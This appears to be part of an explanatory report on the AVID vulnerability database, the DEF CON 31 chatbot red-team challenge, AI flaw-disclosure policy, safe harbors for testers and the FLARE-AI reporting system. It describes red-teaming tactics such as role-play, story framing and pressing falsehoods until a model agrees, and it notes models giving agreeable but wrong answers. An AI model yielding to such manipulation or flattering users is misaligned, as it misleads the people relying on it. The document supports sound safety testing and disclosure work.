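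The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also has an entry for AVID, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites it as related work on AI risks. These mentions show that policy researchers know about the database, but not that they use it regularly.

In May 2026, AVID had 26 followers on Hugging Face. Its one model there, a classifier for measuring regard, had about 5,400 downloads, but software may have fetched many of those automatically when people ran bias tests. No public example has turned up of a developer rejecting a model, or a company fixing one, because of an AVID record. Such decisions often stay private, so some may have happened, but AVID hasn't published user figures or case studies that would show it.

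## Public testing at DEF CON and the rules for reporting AI flaws

Most of AVID's records come from software that tests models automatically. In August 2023, ARVA took part in an attempt to do similar work by hand, in which more than 2,200 people tried to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The event raised the questions of how much public testing can achieve and what should happen after an outsider finds a flaw, and much of ARVA's policy work concerns them.

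### The Generative Red Team Challenge

AI Village organized the event with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury founded, and SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI. The White House's science office supported it. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI each provided a language model. Scale AI built the website players used, which didn't show whose model they were testing.

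Each player got a laptop for 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges worth points. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organizers' slides of early results, includes the text of all 21. In one, the player had to get a hidden credit card number out of the model. In others, the player had to get it to produce wrong arithmetic, an invented law, or a statement that one group of people is worth less than another. Players who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation to judges. The top three scorers each won a $4,500 graphics card.

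According to the slides, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. They submitted 6,384 of the conversations for judging, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides give 45%, perhaps because the judges never graded some submissions. A policy brief by Friedler and colleagues reports more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, which can't be right, because the total would exceed 21,000.

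About 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission. Because players were trying to cause failures, this figure doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Players also spread their effort unevenly. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the "overcorrection" challenge, which asked players to show a model treating a minority group differently because of excessive efforts to avoid bias, drew 191. The event therefore produced far more evidence about leaked secrets than about this subtler kind of unfairness.

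The organizers published a fuller report in 2024. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful tactics resembled ordinary use. Players asked the model to play a role or write a story, or confidently stated falsehoods until the model agreed. A user who mentions their own opinions could unintentionally get a wrong but agreeable answer in the same way. The models mostly matched the hostility of aggressive users without pushing them toward more extreme views, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation.

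The report can't show which company's model was safest, because the dataset doesn't label responses by company and the systems weren't comparable. Some were research models with little safety training, and others had extra filters. Employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies that supplied models, helped write the report, though it describes its analysis as independent.

### What AVID contributed

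AVID was a community partner, not a lead organizer, though its members had helped from early on. The May announcement from AI Village (2023) lists it with Houston Community College, a Tulsa group called Black Tech Street and a student app competition. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* credits Nathan Butters with helping to write the first proposals after the August 2022 conference, when the plan was to test image generators. The planners soon settled on a contest with challenges of varying difficulty, secured laptops, and a process for reporting flaws to companies before making them public. They later dropped images, partly because disturbing pictures affect people more than disturbing text.

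After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people posted its failures all over social media, and companies lost interest in inviting hackers to find more. By the end of January, the organizers had decided to cancel the DEF CON event. Austin Carson, SeedAI's founder, revived the plan with a trial in March at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, where 30 community college students tested an open-source model. AVID members wrote most of the trial's challenges. Chowdhury then led the challenge design for DEF CON, so it is unclear how much of AVID's work survived into the final 21 challenges.

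Few if any of the findings seem to have entered AVID's database, which has only three reports for 2023 and 2024, although 2,702 submissions were accepted at DEF CON. The missing labels probably explain much of this, because an AVID report needs to name the model that failed. It was still a missed opportunity, because the companies had agreed that a disclosure process similar to the one for CVEs would follow six months after the event.

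### Arguments about public testing

The organizers mainly argued that companies had been testing their models in private, with too few people. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, said in the announcement that the problems wouldn't go away until more people knew how to look for them. Alan Mislove, then an official in the White House science office, argued that AI systems need continual testing by people with different backgrounds. A second trial, at Howard University in July 2023, supports his argument, because one grader there lacked the cultural background to judge several submissions. The trial also showed that such events take a lot of work, since it needed about one grader for every five players.

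Some of AVID's own people were less enthusiastic. A week after DEF CON, the op-ed *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) welcomed the chance for amateurs to take part but warned against the hype. The organizers had matched each challenge to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of five principles. The op-ed argued that red-teaming could help with only the first, safe and effective systems, and that the others, such as privacy and protection from discrimination, needed laws and enforcement. This seems right, because learning that a chatbot reveals credit card numbers may help its maker fix it but gives a customer no right to compensation or to a human alternative.

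In October, Friedler and colleagues, again including Blili-Hamelin, described the conditions for effective red-teaming. Testers need a clear definition of success and full access to the system, and someone must have the money and authority to fix what they find. The credit card challenge met the first condition because everyone can agree on whether the model revealed the number. Judges had more to decide for "contradictions" and "overcorrection." On the last condition, the organizers promised the companies the data, but no public list of resulting fixes has turned up.

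The brief also points out that a contest with 21 fixed goals can't reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. Mislove, by contrast, said the event had shown that outside testers can identify "novel AI risks". Both have a point. Players could invent new ways to cause a known kind of harm, and one challenge barred the prompt injections described in a handout. But the contest didn't reward players for finding a new kind of harm.

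In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, the 2025 report from ARVA and Data & Society, Singh and colleagues found an imbalance of power between companies and the public in public testing events. People can test systems that companies have already built but have no say in how those systems are built. Singh and colleagues still thought the events were useful for teaching people how AI fails.

The researchers also compared this testing with three older kinds of red-teaming: arguing the strongest case against a favored plan, acting out an attack or accident, and probing a real system for weaknesses. Chatbot tests rely heavily on the last approach, which is better suited to simulating deliberate attackers than people who encounter harm by accident. One practitioner told the researchers, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." The researchers want evaluation to begin earlier in development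 and to start from the harm people experience in everyday life. Their interviews with 26 people explain well why practitioners disagree but can't show how common each view is, and the researchers openly favor a broad definition of harm.

### When to tell the maker first

On 12 June 2023, two months before DEF CON, ARVA addressed what to do about AI flaws in a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. The agency had asked how to hold AI developers accountable, and ARVA answered two of its 34 questions. Anderson summarizes ARVA's proposals in *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*.

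In one answer, ARVA called for public databases of AI vulnerabilities, modeled on the CVE system and the National Vulnerability Database. It wanted records to include severity scores and remedies where these exist. It also wanted an open process, accountable to outsiders, for deciding what counts as a vulnerability. AVID's own records, such as the one on BERT, do not meet this standard.

ARVA also argued that a tester should tell the company first if there is evidence that the company will take the report seriously and fix the problem. If the tester wants to go public without warning the company, it said, an adjudicating body should consider whether that would be ethical. The body would also explain the flaw to the people affected and help them challenge how the system is used.

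It would be difficult to decide who sits on such a body and to get testers to obey it, since someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online in a minute. A slow panel could also delay a warning that people need, particularly about a company that ignores complaints, which is the case ARVA wanted it to handle.

Some evaluators now write their own rules instead. Transluce, which tests AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warn developers in advance about security vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies only if it is widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious people could use it to cause near-term harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Most problems with a model's behavior fall into a separate category. ARVA bases the timing of disclosure on whether the company is likely to act, while Transluce bases it mainly on the type of flaw. Transluce's test is easier to apply,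 but few cases of bias would pass it because they rarely have a specific fix.

NTIA had no draft policy for the comments to change. The closest thing to a government response came in 2026, when Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. The bill resembles what ARVA had asked for, but there is no evidence that the comments influenced it.

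### Legal protection for testers

Players at DEF CON could attack the models without violating anyone's terms of service. A researcher who tries the same thing at home may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to remove this risk. Blili-Hamelin, one of the 23 authors, also helped write an accompanying open letter, which he and colleagues endorsed on ARVA's behalf.

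The authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. These examples come from the authors' own circle, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. Researchers seem to have feared lawsuits more often than they faced them. But OpenAI had already argued in court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it, had in effect hacked its model while researching the case.

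The paper proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research, including under US laws against unauthorized computer access and bypassing copy protection. Under the technical safe harbor, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and to offer an appeal if it does. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges, which people who test image generators could face because producing certain pictures for any reason is a crime in some places.

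The main objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get none. This reply is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions. A company's filters have to act during the conversation, because a later finding of bad faith can't take back dangerous instructions that a model has already given. Longpre and colleagues recognize this difficulty, and one of their solutions is for universities or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This is safer, but it would exclude some of the independent researchers whom the proposal is meant to help.

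Before publication, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the authors found the wording ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbors, but only for traditional security research, and both reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

The paper also suggested that the US AI Safety Institute Consortium could promote safe harbors among companies. ARVA had joined the consortium a month earlier, and NIST's member list includes six of the seven AI companies whose policies the paper compares. The exception is Midjourney, which had suspended the most researchers, according to the paper. No evidence has been found that the consortium took up the idea.

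Progress since then has mostly come from industry. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, introduced a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the framework covers safety and other unexpected behavior as well as security, but helps only if a company adopts it. State lawmakers have concentrated on developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills included a safe harbor for researchers who use AI to look for security flaws, which is related to testing the AI itself but not the same.

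Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence. Longpre and colleagues had a similar worry about earlier access programs, which seemed to favor researchers with connections at the company. Invited evaluators don't need a safe harbor, so these arrangements do little for researchers who find flaws without an invitation.

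### One report for many recipients

Researchers with legal protection still need to know whom to tell about a flaw, and the same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, each with its own reporting form. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, including Blili-Hamelin and Butters, proposed a standard flaw report, legal protection for testers and a center to coordinate disclosure. The paper's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), lists AVID among the efforts the work built on. The announcement recommends that reports of bad outputs state how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts. This would help developers tell a persistent failure from a single odd answer, which was hard to do with the DEF CON format.

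Some of the same authors then built a system for such reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, including AVID's, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Butters is an author, and three of the experts came from ARVA. A report goes through four main stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the process, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and the site explains which authorities to contact.
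2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, out of a maximum of 30.
3. The site creates a file that other software can read. The reporter can download it, and the site doesn't need to store a copy.
4. The reporter can have the site send the file to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, some of which it suggests.

A recipient can then fix the flaw or, as Carnegie Mellon University explains, coordinate a response among the affected companies. This would fill a gap in AVID's process, since the survey found that AVID is one of four systems out of 12 with no way to share reports with others who need them. AVID does make reports public, and its form has only six required fields, compared with 15 for MITRE ATLAS.

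FLARE-AI's reports fit AVID's format, but the paper doesn't say that AVID has agreed to receive them. The paper lists CERT (Carnegie Mellon's center for coordinating responses to security flaws), MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators, and says that several of them have promised to connect to the system. Most earlier proposals got a weaker response from companies, though this promise doesn't commit anyone to acting on the reports they receive.

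No published results yet show whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the system as a way to reduce friction, but that also makes bad reports easier to send. Security researchers warned the designers that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system. Chowdhury thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but has raised the same problem, and she doubts that such schemes can work without the backing of credible, authoritative organizations.

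Ordinary software companies already have this problem. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, says that GitHub split its reward program into public and private schemes. FLARE-AI pays no rewards, which removes one reason to submit bad reports, but one sent to ten organizations still wastes time at all ten. Requiring reporters to measure how often a failure occurs would discourage careless reports, but FLARE-AI makes that field optional to keep the form short.

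In a stricter 2024 follow-up to the DEF CON challenge, participants received a description of what the model was supposed to do, submitted statistical evidence of failures, and could take disputes to an independent panel, according to Longpre and colleagues. The panel resembled the adjudicating body that ARVA had proposed to NTIA a year earlier, but it only had to settle disputes at one organized event. A panel for FLARE-AI would have to handle reports about any AI system from anyone who filled in the form.
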